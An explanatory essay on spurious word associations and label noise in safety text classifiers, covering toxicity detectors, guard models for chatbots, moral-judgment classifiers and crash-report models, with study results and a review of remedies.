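Website moderators use text classifiers to find abusive comments, AI companies use them to find dangerous requests, and accident investigators use them to find particular kinds of accident. If an unrelated word is associated with the harmful label in the training data, the classifier may raise false alarms on harmless texts that contain it. The classifier may also miss harmful texts containing a word associated with the harmless label, as "gamergate" is in the Waseem and Hovy tweets.

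A false alarm may lead a site to delete a legitimate comment or a chatbot to refuse a reasonable request. These errors affect people who use words the classifier wrongly associates with harm, so someone who often writes about their religion may encounter them repeatedly. A miss leaves abuse online, lets a dangerous request reach the chatbot, or leaves a hazard uncounted.

Missing a harmful text is usually worse than flagging a harmless one, but harmless texts are far more common. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 99 false alarms, while raising the miss rate by one point lets through one more harmful prompt. The two changes are equally bad only if one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. That could be true if the missed prompt asks for help with a weapon, but probably not if it is a rude remark. Accuracy gives both errors the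 same weight, so a classifier that labels all 10,000 prompts harmless is 99% accurate even though it misses every harmful one.

### Why safety data invites these errors

Abuse is so rare in random samples that dataset builders usually search for it by keyword or topic. This is how "football" became associated with the abuse label in the Waseem and Hovy tweets. Developers can also strengthen such associations when they balance the labels by discarding harmless texts.

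Suppose that 200 of 10,000 comments are abusive, and that a word occurs in 10% of the abusive comments and 1% of the harmless ones. The developer keeps all the abusive comments and a random 200 of the harmless ones.

| | Abusive comments with the word | Harmless comments with the word | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 comments | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Balanced set of 400 | 20 | 2 | 91% |

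The word is ten times as common in abusive comments either way, and the developer can correct for the new mix of labels by raising the threshold for calling a comment abusive. The loss of harmless examples is a bigger problem. A classifier might learn what distinguishes harmless uses of the word from abusive ones if it has 98 harmless examples, but probably not if it has two, and mislabelling one of them would leave only one.

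Annotators also have to decide what counts as harmful, often with little guidance. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Anthropic published for training language models on human preferences. For the part about harm, crowd workers tried to provoke harmful responses from a model and then picked the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm because it wanted more varied conversations. Some workers asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup.

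The researchers then read about 4,200 of the responses that the workers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were what a safe model should produce, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 43.7% were themselves harmful, though less so than the alternative. The remaining 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.

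Even if the workers' comparisons were all correct, a developer who used the preferred responses as examples of harmless text would mislabel nearly half of them. Many of the others would teach the classifier to associate nonsense with safety.

Clearer instructions wouldn't remove every disagreement. The two experts who labelled safeguarding reports agreed only moderately, even though they worked from a fixed list of themes. If annotators disagree most about texts that contain a certain word, the resulting label noise is feature-dependent, and collecting more labels in the same way won't correct it.

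### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

The best-known false positives in safety labelling involve words for groups of people, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish". These words describe who someone is and don't make a comment toxic, but people also use them when attacking those groups, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse.

Dixon and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2018, and researchers still use their list of 50 identity terms. In 2019, Borkan and colleagues published measures of such bias for Civil Comments, the dataset that Qiao and Low later used. Comments in that dataset that mention certain groups are more likely to be toxic than other comments, and classifiers tend to exaggerate the difference.

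*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) tested whether cheap, biased labels make such errors worse. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate the human labels in Civil Comments, stopping early so that the networks still made mistakes. The networks then relabelled 878,620 other comments with about 95% accuracy, while a further 46,232 kept their human labels. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on either the human labels alone or both sets of labels.

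To measure false alarms, they compared pairs of non-toxic comments, one that mentions a given group and one that doesn't. An unbiased classifier should give the first comment the higher toxicity score half the time. The classifier trained only on human labels did so 67.7% of the time, averaged over 13 groups. One trained on both kinds of label, with a marker showing which kind each comment had, did so 68.2% of the time. (The study subtracts the expected 50% and reports these figures as 17.7% and 18.2%.)

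The machine-made labels therefore added only half a percentage point to the bias, most of which was there without them. This is less surprising because the networks that made those labels were trained on human labels from the same dataset. Labels from hurried or prejudiced annotators could have a larger effect.

The classifier with the lowest bias on the false-alarm measure was not the most accurate. It was trained only on human labels and reached an AUC of just over 94%. The most accurate classifiers, which were trained on all the labels and then on the human ones alone, reached about 94.9%.

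The 67.7% figure probably overstates the effect of the identity terms, because the two comments in each pair differ in many other ways. Comments that mention religion or race may well be angrier on average, even when annotators label them non-toxic. Replacing only the identity term in a comment would be a better test.

In Qiao and Low's 2024 experiments on the same dataset, worst-group accuracy was about 21 points lower when the training data kept more of the original link between toxicity and mentions of Black people. The worst group could be either harmless or toxic comments, so the difference could reflect either more false alarms or more misses.

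The same imbalance appears in data for training language models. Chehbouni and colleagues counted Dixon's 50 terms in the two parts of the Helpful and Harmless dataset. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the part where workers tried to provoke harmful responses, and "old", "young" and "American" in the part where they asked for ordinary help.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

A guard model is a language model that checks requests to a chatbot, its responses, or both. Guard models and chatbots fine-tuned for safety can react to a text's wording instead of its meaning. Chehbouni and colleagues link safety fine-tuning to refusals of harmless requests that vary between demographic groups.

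NotInject is a set of harmless prompts for measuring how often classifiers raise false alarms about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a text to make a language model follow them. Each prompt contains one, two or three words that are typical of such attacks.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran eight guard models, including their own, LLaDA-Guard, on NotInject. The table shows how many prompts each guard wrongly flagged, out of 113 for each number of alarming words.

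| Guard model | One alarming word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granite's increase from 2 to 12 is unlikely to be chance, since an increase that large would occur only about 1% of the time if the number of alarming words had no effect. Lek and colleagues also describe Qwen3Guard and WildGuard as more defensive when there are more alarming words, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Even Qwen3Guard's increase from 0 to 4 would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

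These are also different prompts, so those with three alarming words may be longer or more unusual in other ways. This pattern would be expected if Granite relied on the words, but removing them from the same prompts would be a more direct test.

A guard can avoid false alarms by flagging very little, so testing it also requires harmful texts. The next table shows how often each guard flagged harmless prompts in PHTest, a collection of prompts that only look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". It also gives each guard's average F1 for the unsafe label on six datasets that mix safe and unsafe texts.

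| Guard model | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 on mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion parameters | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian, 5 billion | 26.7% | 82.3 |
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion | 72.1% | 70.1 |

The large ShieldGemma model has the fewest false alarms here but misses many harmful prompts. On XSTest, one of the prompt datasets, its F1 was 41. If it raised no false alarms there, it caught only about 26% of the unsafe prompts. It was much better at ranking prompts by risk than at classifying them, so its threshold is probably too high for these datasets. A lower threshold would catch more harmful prompts but also flag some harmless ones.

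LLaDA-Guard has a better balance. It raised no false alarms on 339 NotInject prompts, but this doesn't mean that it ignores alarming words. It still flagged about one in eight of the harmless prompts in PHTest, and its true false-alarm rate on prompts like those in NotInject could be as high as about 0.9%.

LLaDA-Guard works differently from the other guards, which predict a label directly from the text. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. Its score is

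*s* = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe),

and it flags the text if *s* is above zero. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the guard take account of the whole text instead of a few striking words.

That may be why it did well on NotInject, but the guards also differ in their training data and underlying language models. The researchers compared both ways of scoring within LLaDA-Guard, and theirs gave a higher F1, but they used the mixed datasets rather than NotInject. They were also testing their own model, so an independent test would be useful.

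### Small classifiers and large guard models

These results may not apply to a classifier trained on a few hundred comments. LLaDA-Guard has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 40,000 labelled examples, in addition to the text used to train its underlying language model. The examples were split evenly between safe and unsafe texts, and between prompts alone and prompts with responses.

An unrelated word that occurs in 1% of texts can, by chance, appear under only one label in a dataset of 500 texts, but this practically never happens in one of 40,000. When a guard model trained on a dataset that large raises false alarms on common words, the cause is therefore more likely to be how developers collected or labelled the texts, or what the underlying model learned beforehand, than chance.

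Accidental links in a small classifier, like the one between "harbour" and praise, are a poor guide to what goes wrong in a large guard model. A guard model's good result on NotInject also doesn't show that a small classifier is safe.

### Moral judgements that ignore a changed detail

*Moral Stories* is a dataset of short stories built around social norms, such as "You should not pressure someone to start smoking." Each story describes a situation, a person's intention, a moral and an immoral action, and the consequences of each action. The classifier's task is to label an action moral or immoral.

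Fitzgerald (2024) tested a RoBERTa classifier for this dataset in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, a paper for an AI alignment course. The dataset has 20,000 training rows, and the classifier correctly labelled 99.55% of 2,000 ordinary test rows. Fitzgerald then built a contrast set, which consists of test examples edited to find out what a classifier responds to. Some edits should change the label and others should not.

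| Edit | Should the label change? | Edited stories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different names or genders | no | 324 | 100% |
| A different or misleading norm | no | 333 | 98.2% |
| A verdict or loaded wording added | no | 328 | 71.7% |
| Facts of the story changed | yes | 188 | 51.6% |
| Only the object changed (part of the row above) | yes | 23 | 26.1% |

In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, and Fitzgerald changed the gift to candy cigarettes. The word "cigarettes" is relevant but insufficient, much like "traitor" in the tweets about moral values. A classifier that relies on "cigarettes" and gives no weight to "candy" will still label the gift immoral, which is a false positive.

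Other edits can make a classifier miss a harmful act. In one example labelled moral, Lori, who has a stressful job, takes a few days' holiday at the beach. In the edited version, she leaves her newborn baby at home in its crib. A classifier that keeps its original answer wrongly labels this moral. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of error.

The classifier's 51.6% accuracy on edited stories apparently comes from failing to respond to about half of the edits, rather than from guessing. There are only two labels and it was almost always right about unedited stories, so a wrong answer on an edited story usually means that its prediction didn't change. When the edit changed an object, it was right on only six of 23 stories, though with so few stories the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 47%.

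Fitzgerald summarises the result as a fall from 99.8% to as low as 51% after edits of as few as three to five words. The dataset's creators got the 99.8% score with their own model, but using 99.55% instead barely changes the comparison. Some of the edits, including Lori's, were longer than five words.

The drop probably overstates how often the classifier was wrong, because some of the new labels are questionable. In one story, which the dataset labels immoral, George calls an ambulance for a minor cut from a nail. Fitzgerald made the nail rusty and changed the label to moral. But a rusty nail is a reason to see a doctor, not obviously to call an ambulance. The edited story still ends with an annoyed ambulance crew and an embarrassed George, which suggests he was wrong to call. Having several people label the edited stories would show how many of the classifier's apparent mistakes are reasonable.

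Another possible problem is that Fitzgerald edited the first 333 rows of the dataset. If the classifier had seen any of these stories during training, it may have memorised their original labels. This would make it look less sensitive to changed facts than it would be on new stories.

Adding a false verdict also misled the classifier. Its accuracy fell to 77.1% on stories with statements such as one saying that someone "displays moral behavior" by coercing classmates, and to 59.4% on stories with subtler wording. Again, some of the subtler changes affect the facts. In one, a man who holds out his hand to a cat now does so "threateningly", and it seems fair to judge that act differently.

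The edits to names and genders come closest to a test for spurious words. Fitzgerald used ChatGPT to swap the genders and to replace names with ones from a list of popular baby names in New York City, leaving out those for white children. The classifier made no errors on the 324 edited stories, so its true error rate on such edits is probably below 1%. The contrast set therefore gives little reason to think that the classifier relies on irrelevant details, though it is decent evidence that the classifier overlooks relevant ones.

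### Crash narratives

Classifiers for accident reports can have a different problem, because a word that is irrelevant to one question may be relevant to another. The US road safety agency keeps a database in which investigators describe each crash in a short text. In *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives*, Wang, Kovaceva and colleagues (2025) trained models to work out from these texts how the vehicles collided. They used seven labels, including "rear-end", "head-on" and "unknown". They trained the models on about 3,000 crashes from 2020 and tested them on 2,000 from 2021.

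| Model | Accuracy | F1, averaged over labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (TextRNN) | 41.9% | 0.09 |
| FastText | 78.8% | 0.34 |
| BERT | 92.9% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 95.1% | 0.78 |

BERT's F1 is much lower than its accuracy, so it must have done badly on some of the rarer labels. Head-on collisions are rare in this database but can be deadly, so a safety agency might care more about catching them than about overall accuracy.

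The recurrent network's F1 is close to what a classifier would get by giving nearly every crash the same label. The network probably never learned the task, so its score is little evidence of whether recurrent models avoid irrelevant words.

Wang and colleagues also changed some of the training labels at random. With less than 30% noise, BERT, FastText and the Llama model all lost little accuracy. The researchers suggest that random errors push a model in different directions and largely cancel out, while the correct labels consistently push it in one. With more noise, the Llama model's accuracy fell sharply.

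Real errors in these labels may not cancel out this way. The database derives the collision type by applying rules to other information that investigators enter by hand. If investigators consistently misread one kind of situation, the label noise will be feature-dependent instead of random.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the number of crashes in the training set from 200 to 2,000. BERT and FastText did better than the Llama model with fewer than 400 crashes, but the Llama model overtook them at around 500. This is useful for someone choosing a model for a small dataset, but the comparison covers only accuracy and F1. The researchers didn't replace individual words to see whether the predictions changed, so the experiment doesn't show which of these models, if any, rely on spurious words.

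Some of the original labels were probably wrong too. About 1.6% of crashes were labelled "unknown", but the researchers read these and found that many fit another label. Leaving out the "unknown" label raised BERT's accuracy to 94.3%. The models often agreed on a more specific label, which the researchers take as evidence that the database was wrong.

Models trained on the same data can learn the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. For instance, the database distinguishes vehicles that leave the road under control from those that leave it after losing control. Several fine-tuned models differed from the database in similar ways on how common each type was. The researchers found some errors in the database but also think the models missed part of the distinction. Such mistakes could lead a prevention programme to choose the wrong measures,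 since loss of control on a wet road calls for different ones than a deliberate swerve.

The second task was harder, with 98 possible crash types and a separate label for each vehicle. BERT correctly labelled about 69% of vehicles in crashes with one or two vehicles, and 77% to 78% in larger crashes. According to the researchers, larger crashes are often pile-ups in which many of the vehicles have the same type. In a two-vehicle crash, the types often differ, and the text switches back and forth between the vehicles.

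If one car brakes and another runs into it, "braked" matters for the first car's label but could mislead a model labelling the second. A developer therefore can't put "braked" on a fixed list of irrelevant words and replace it everywhere, as in the protocol for 500 texts. Instead, the developer would have to change a detail about one vehicle that doesn't affect the other's crash type, then check whether the prediction for the other vehicle stays the same.

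## What reduces reliance on unrelated words, and at what cost

Remedies for spurious words may require better labels, a list of the suspect words, or data from several sources. A few require none of these because they try to find the minority examples automatically. These are the most convenient, but wrong labels disrupt them the most.

### Correcting labels or collecting more

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compares three ways of spending a fixed budget of 12,000 labels. The first is to label 12,000 texts once. The second is to label 4,000 texts three times and take the majority vote. The third is to label 10,000 texts once, train a classifier on them, and buy two more labels for each of the 1,000 texts with the highest loss. The table shows scores averaged over three classifiers, ranging from a bag-of-words model to a large pretrained encoder.

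| Use of the budget | Offensive language | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 texts, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 texts, three labels each | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 texts, 1,000 of them relabelled | 81.6 | 59.1 |
| 12,000 texts with the best available labels (over budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 |

Labelling every example three times was the worst choice for every classifier. Targeted relabelling did slightly better than single labels on average, but on offensive language it lowered the largest model's score from 86.0 to 85.4. Even the best available labels added only half a point on that task. These are also average scores, which can hide a classifier's reliance on unrelated words.

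Relabelling high-loss texts is safer than deleting them, because correctly labelled minority examples stay in the dataset. But it can miss the errors that matter most, which are wrong labels on minority examples. In the earlier example of 200 book and movie reviews with 20% noise, a classifier that has learned the word rule ("book" means praise, "movie" means complaint) gives a high loss to 36 ordinary reviews with wrong labels and 16 minority examples with correct ones. Fixing the 36 leaves four wrong labels, all on minority examples that fit the word rule because they are mislabelled. The genuine rule now has 4 exceptions and the spurious rule 16, so the genuine rule's advantage is still 12, as it was before the relabelling. To raise it to 20, someone has to relabel the texts that contain the suspect word, whatever their loss.

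Relabelling can work well when the developer knows which texts to suspect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) studied classifiers that too often flag tweets in African American English as toxic. The researchers used GPT-3 to translate such tweets into white-aligned English, and relabelled some of the originals as non-toxic. This reduced false alarms on these tweets more than any of the debiasing methods they tried, while F1 fell by one point. Part of that drop may not be a real loss, since the test labels contain the same bias. The researchers checked 50 of the new labels and agreed with 84%.

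### Masking the suspect words

A developer who knows which words are spurious can replace them with a placeholder in both training and new texts, so that the classifier can't use them. Khani and Liang (2020) tested this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They took about 11,000 Wikipedia comments that mention at least one of 17 identity terms, trained a classifier on only 500 of them, and repeated this 50 times.

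Masking identity terms lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%, but swapping one term for another no longer changed the classifier's predictions. Without masking, accuracy is 74.9% when each comment is given the identity term most likely to cause an error.

The average loss was small, but the changes for some groups were much larger. Accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments containing "gay" but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Masking therefore removed many false alarms about the word but caused the classifier to miss much more abuse. Some of those apparent misses may be due to questionable labels, since Khani and Liang found signs of bias in the annotations.

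They also explain why removing a spurious feature can hurt even when the labels are correct and the genuine features contain all the information needed. Suppose the correct rule is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are genuine features, and a spurious feature equals *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. As in Qiao and Low's analysis, training finds the smallest weights that fit the data.

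- Without *s*, the model puts a weight of 2 on *z*₁ and 0 on *z*₂. The squared weights add up to 4.
- With *s*, it puts a weight of 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*. The squared weights add up to only 2.

Because *s* contains α*z*₂, a model that uses *s* implicitly gives *z*₂ a weight of α. The right weight is 2, so this is better than ignoring *z*₂ whenever α is between 0 and 4. In a toxicity classifier, *z*₂ might be an insult that appears in none of the 500 labelled comments. If people often use that insult together with an identity term, the weight on the term partly makes up for the missing weight on the insult. With more training data, fewer genuine features are missing, and in Khani and Liang's image experiments, removing the spurious feature then reduced accuracy less.

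Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. If a genuine feature and two spurious ones always occur together in training, the smallest weights that add up to 2 are two thirds each. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight of the other to 1. A small dataset may contain dozens of words like "harbour", so masking the 20 most suspicious ones probably shifts some weight to the rest.

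Khani and Liang's partial repair uses the unmasked classifier to label additional texts, then trains a new classifier on both the original and the added labels, with the identity terms masked. This raised accuracy on the toxic comments from 89.0% to 89.6%. In their linear model, the new classifier makes exactly the same predictions as the old one on ordinary texts, because it reconstructs the spurious feature from the other features. Swapping an identity term therefore doesn't change its predictions, but changing the words that usually accompany the term still may.

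### Reweighting the training texts

Reweighting keeps every word in place but changes how much each training text counts. Serrano, Dodge and Smith, in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, did this for thousands of words at once. They looked for weights *q*ᵢ, one per text, such that for every word *j* and every label *y*

Σ *q*ᵢ (over texts with word *j* and label *y*) / Σ *q*ᵢ (over all texts with word *j*) = 1/(number of labels).

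If the weights satisfied this exactly, no single word would predict the label. The researchers used an optimiser to get as close as possible, then multiplied each text's loss by its weight during training. They used SNLI and two other collections of text pairs, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). The table shows how far, on average, the label shares of single words and two-word phrases were from balance before and after reweighting.

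| Dataset | Words in the optimisation | Single words | Two-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |

Single words became more balanced but phrases less so, much as one would expect from Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument about "very good". On a fourth dataset, MNLI, the method made single words less balanced too (from 0.022 to 0.084).

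To test whether reweighting had changed the models, Serrano and colleagues picked the 50 words most strongly linked to each label. Among test texts containing these words, they compared accuracy on texts with the word's usual label and texts with another label. A model that ignores the link should do equally well on both. After reweighting, RoBERTa still did significantly better on the usual labels for SNLI and QQP, with *p*-values of at most 0.000012. QNLI showed no clear difference, but the evidence of one had been weak even before reweighting.

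LSTMs trained from scratch showed strong evidence of bias on all three datasets, so the bias can't come only from pretraining. For QQP, the evidence was even stronger after reweighting, although the paper says *p*-values generally rose. These results add a little to the evidence that simple recurrent models also make such errors.

It isn't clear how much bias remained, because even a small difference can produce a tiny *p*-value in a large test set. Texts with unusual labels may also be harder to classify or more often mislabelled, which would lower accuracy on them even if the model ignored the word.

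The effect is modest partly because reweighting adds no new examples. In SNLI, "nobody" appears in 2,368 pairs labelled contradiction and in 13 with one of the other two labels. To balance the three labels for this word alone, each of the 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction pair. The model would still be trained on only 13 examples of "nobody" without a contradiction.

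The problem is worse in a small dataset. "Harbour" appears in five positive reviews and no negative ones, so no weighting of the reviews can balance it across the two labels. Serrano and colleagues left out words that never appear with one of the labels and words that occur fewer than 100 times. In a dataset of 500 texts, those exclusions would leave almost every accidental link unaddressed.

A simpler version needs only a few suspect words. It groups the texts by word and label, then either gives small groups more weight or discards texts until every group is the size of the smallest. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) describes both as standard methods. But in the 200 reviews with 20% noise, the developer sees only the recorded labels, so the apparent minority group is the 52 exceptions from before, 36 of which are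 mislabeled. Giving them half the total weight raises the effective noise rate from 20% to 36%.

Weighting still increases the genuine rule's advantage over the spurious one. Before weighting, the genuine rule fits 80% of the labels and the spurious rule fits 74%. Afterwards, they fit 64% and 50%. Whether the larger advantage is worth the poorer fit depends on how well the classifier learns at a noise rate of 36%, and a model that memorises its training texts probably won't learn well.

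### Comparing several sources

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't need a list of suspect words. It needs training data from at least two sources, called environments, in which the spurious link differs in strength while the genuine one stays the same. The usual version of the method minimises

Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ (d*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)²].

Φ is the classifier, and *R*ₑ is its average loss on source *e*. *w* multiplies the classifier's outputs and stays fixed at 1. The derivative shows whether making every prediction more or less confident would lower the loss on that source. The penalty is zero if the classifier's confidence is right for every source, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

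Suppose a word matches the label 70% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. Ordinary training on equal amounts of both gives it a confidence of 80%, which is too high for the first source and too low for the second. The derivatives are about +0.14 and −0.14. With λ = 100, the penalty is about 3.8, while using the word reduces the total loss by only about 0.4, so training gives the word almost no weight. A relevant word that matches the label 80% of the time in both sources gets no penalty.

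Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on links that arise in three ways:

- **The label determines the word.** They inserted "moon" or "sun" throughout book reviews, depending on the label.
- **A hidden cause affects both.** An unobserved factor influenced the label and also determined which cue they added.
- **Selection.** They kept texts more often when a feature, such as length, matched the label.

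They used between about 87,000 and 128,000 texts per task and trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on texts where the link was reversed, first with ordinary training and then with IRM.

| Origin of the link | Helpful or unhelpful book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label determines the word | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
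| A hidden cause affects both | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM was better in all nine cases. But on texts where the link between word and label still held, it was 2 to 12 points worse, because it no longer used that link.

Label noise widened the gap between ordinary training and IRM in two of the three situations. When the label determined the inserted word, raising the noise from 0% to 25% lowered the accuracy of ordinary training on reversed book reviews from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM stayed at about 67%. However, Grunenwald and colleagues changed the labels before they inserted the words, so a wrong label usually came with a matching word. With 25% noise, the meaning of a text could match at most 75% of the labels, while the inserted word matched about 80%. Random label errors added to existing texts don't favour the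 word in this way. The experiment is closer to keyword labelling, where the word and the wrong label also occur together.

With a hidden common cause, ordinary training scored higher than IRM at every noise rate. On book reviews, for example, it scored 78.4% without noise and 73.8% with 25% noise, while IRM scored 73.7% and 71.0%. This contradicts the paper's statement that IRM consistently does better, and it is hard to reconcile with the middle row of the table. The noise results average over several link strengths, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also chose λ using accuracy on reversed texts, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

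Their warning about meaningful features comes from a test with actors' names. They changed 5% of the film reviews, adding "Morgan Freeman" mostly to positive ones and "Adam Sandler" mostly to negative ones. An encoder already has associations with these names from pretraining. The table shows accuracy on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the misleading actor.

| Training | Unmodified reviews | Misleading actor |
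|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 57.4 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6 | 67.1 |

The strong penalty made the names less harmful but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by more than four points. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) avoided such a loss in overall accuracy but left most of the sensitivity to the names. To choose λ, a developer therefore needs some idea of how often the misleading cases will occur.

IRM also can't detect a link that is equally strong in every source. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work that found little benefit when the sources were different genres of text. Splitting one small dataset in two doesn't help with accidental links either. If three of the five "harbour" reviews land in one half and two in the other, the word predicts the label perfectly in both halves, so the link looks stable.

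### Finding minority examples automatically

Several methods try to work without groups, word lists or sources. Just Train Twice (JTT), for example, trains a classifier, then trains a second one with more weight on the texts the first got wrong. If the first classifier relies on a shortcut, its mistakes should mostly be on minority examples.

Methods for handling shortcuts can fail when labels are wrong, because they emphasise texts with a high loss. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) points out that methods for handling noise do the opposite and rely on texts with a low loss. On artificial data with wrong labels, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that JTT mainly gave extra weight to the mislabelled examples and then memorised them.

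The counts from the book and movie reviews suggest that when a classifier follows the spurious association, most of its apparent mistakes are wrong labels if the random noise rate is higher than the share of minority examples. With 10% minority examples, noise above 10% is too much for the method. A stronger spurious association leaves fewer minority examples, so the method can tolerate less noise.

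Interpolated learning, or InterpoLL, is a newer method of this kind. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a very small encoder and treat the texts it misclassifies as minority examples. While training the main classifier, they mix the vector of each majority text *i* with that of a random minority text *j* that has the same label:

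*z*ᵢ = (1 − *m*) *f*(*x*ᵢ) + *m* *f*(*x*ⱼ), with *m* drawn evenly between 0 and 0.5.

Here *f*(*x*) is the encoder's vector for text *x*. For instance, InterpoLL would add a small amount of the vector for a positive movie review to that of a positive book review. This weakens the contribution of "book" but keeps the features of praise that both reviews share. The table compares BERT's results under ordinary training with those under InterpoLL.

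| Task | All test texts | Minority or challenge texts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 84.9 → 84.6 | 62.4 → 75.6 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 85.2 → 84.7 | 63.5 → 73.9 |
| Abusive tweets | 81.3 → 78.8 | 35.6 → 61.2 |

InterpoLL produced large gains but lowered average accuracy modestly and increased training time on MNLI from four hours to five. It also beat methods that use information about which examples belong to the minority.

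Korakakis and colleagues report that InterpoLL also resists label noise, but this result is hard to interpret. With only 5% of labels wrong, ordinary BERT fell from 84.9% to 41.8% on MNLI and from 85.2% to 44.3% on CivilComments, which is worse than a coin flip. Other studies found that so little random noise barely affects BERT, so something else probably went wrong in those runs. InterpoLL's scores were also much lower, at 64.8% and 62.8%.

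Higher noise rates may cause problems. The small encoder found about 95% to 97% of the true minority examples, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the texts it picked were mislabelled. If it followed the word rule in the 200 noisy reviews, 36 of the 52 texts it picked would have wrong labels. Most of the vectors labelled positive and mixed into positive reviews would then come from complaints.

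*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not use the loss. It compares each training example with a reference set of mostly minority examples and gives more weight to those that resemble the set. The paper reports that this method had the best worst-group accuracy of those compared, including when the wrong labels were concentrated in the minority groups. But the method requires a validation set with correct labels and known groups, from which the reference set is drawn.

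### What to do with 500 noisy labels

Building a clean validation set can easily take as much work as cleaning the training data. If one text in ten is a minority example, finding 50 of them means carefully labelling about 500 texts, which is enough work to check every label in the training set. The work is far greater for an accidental link. A word like "harbour" occurs in about 1% of texts, half of them negative, so finding 50 negative texts with the word would mean reading about 10,000 randomly chosen texts.

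The choice is therefore mostly between checking old labels and adding new ones. Either can restore the advantage that the genuine rule loses to random noise, according to Qiao and Low's formula. The table assumes that careful checking corrects every error and that new labels are as noisy as the old ones.

| Wrong labels | New texts that help as much as checking all 500 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 125 |
| 20% | 333 |
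| 25% | 500 |
| 30% | 750 |
| 40% | 2,000 |

If checking a text takes as long as labelling a new one, adding texts is the better use of time below 25% label noise, and checking is better above it. New texts also weaken accidental links between words and labels, which even perfect labels can't do. Chen and colleagues likewise found that adding texts helped more than adding labels per text, though their datasets were much larger. But if a keyword rule produced the labels, adding texts labelled by the same rule would only strengthen the link between keyword and label. Relabelling 50 random texts first gives a rough estimate of the noise rate and may reveal such a pattern.

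New labels help most on texts that contain the suspect words. A developer can search unlabelled texts for 20 such words and label five texts for each, or about 100 in total. Five new "harbour" reviews would typically change the word's count from 5 positive and 0 negative to about 7 or 8 positive and 2 or 3 negative. With random sampling, a developer would need to label about 500 new texts to get five that contain "harbour".

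The developer should label every comment the search finds instead of picking those with a particular label. The new comments must also have the same mix of labels as the rest of the training set. If the original 500 are half toxic and the new comments are 10% toxic, the suspect words will become signs of a harmless comment. Adding random comments from the same source that don't contain these words avoids this, because the new comments with the words then have the same mix of labels as the new comments without them.

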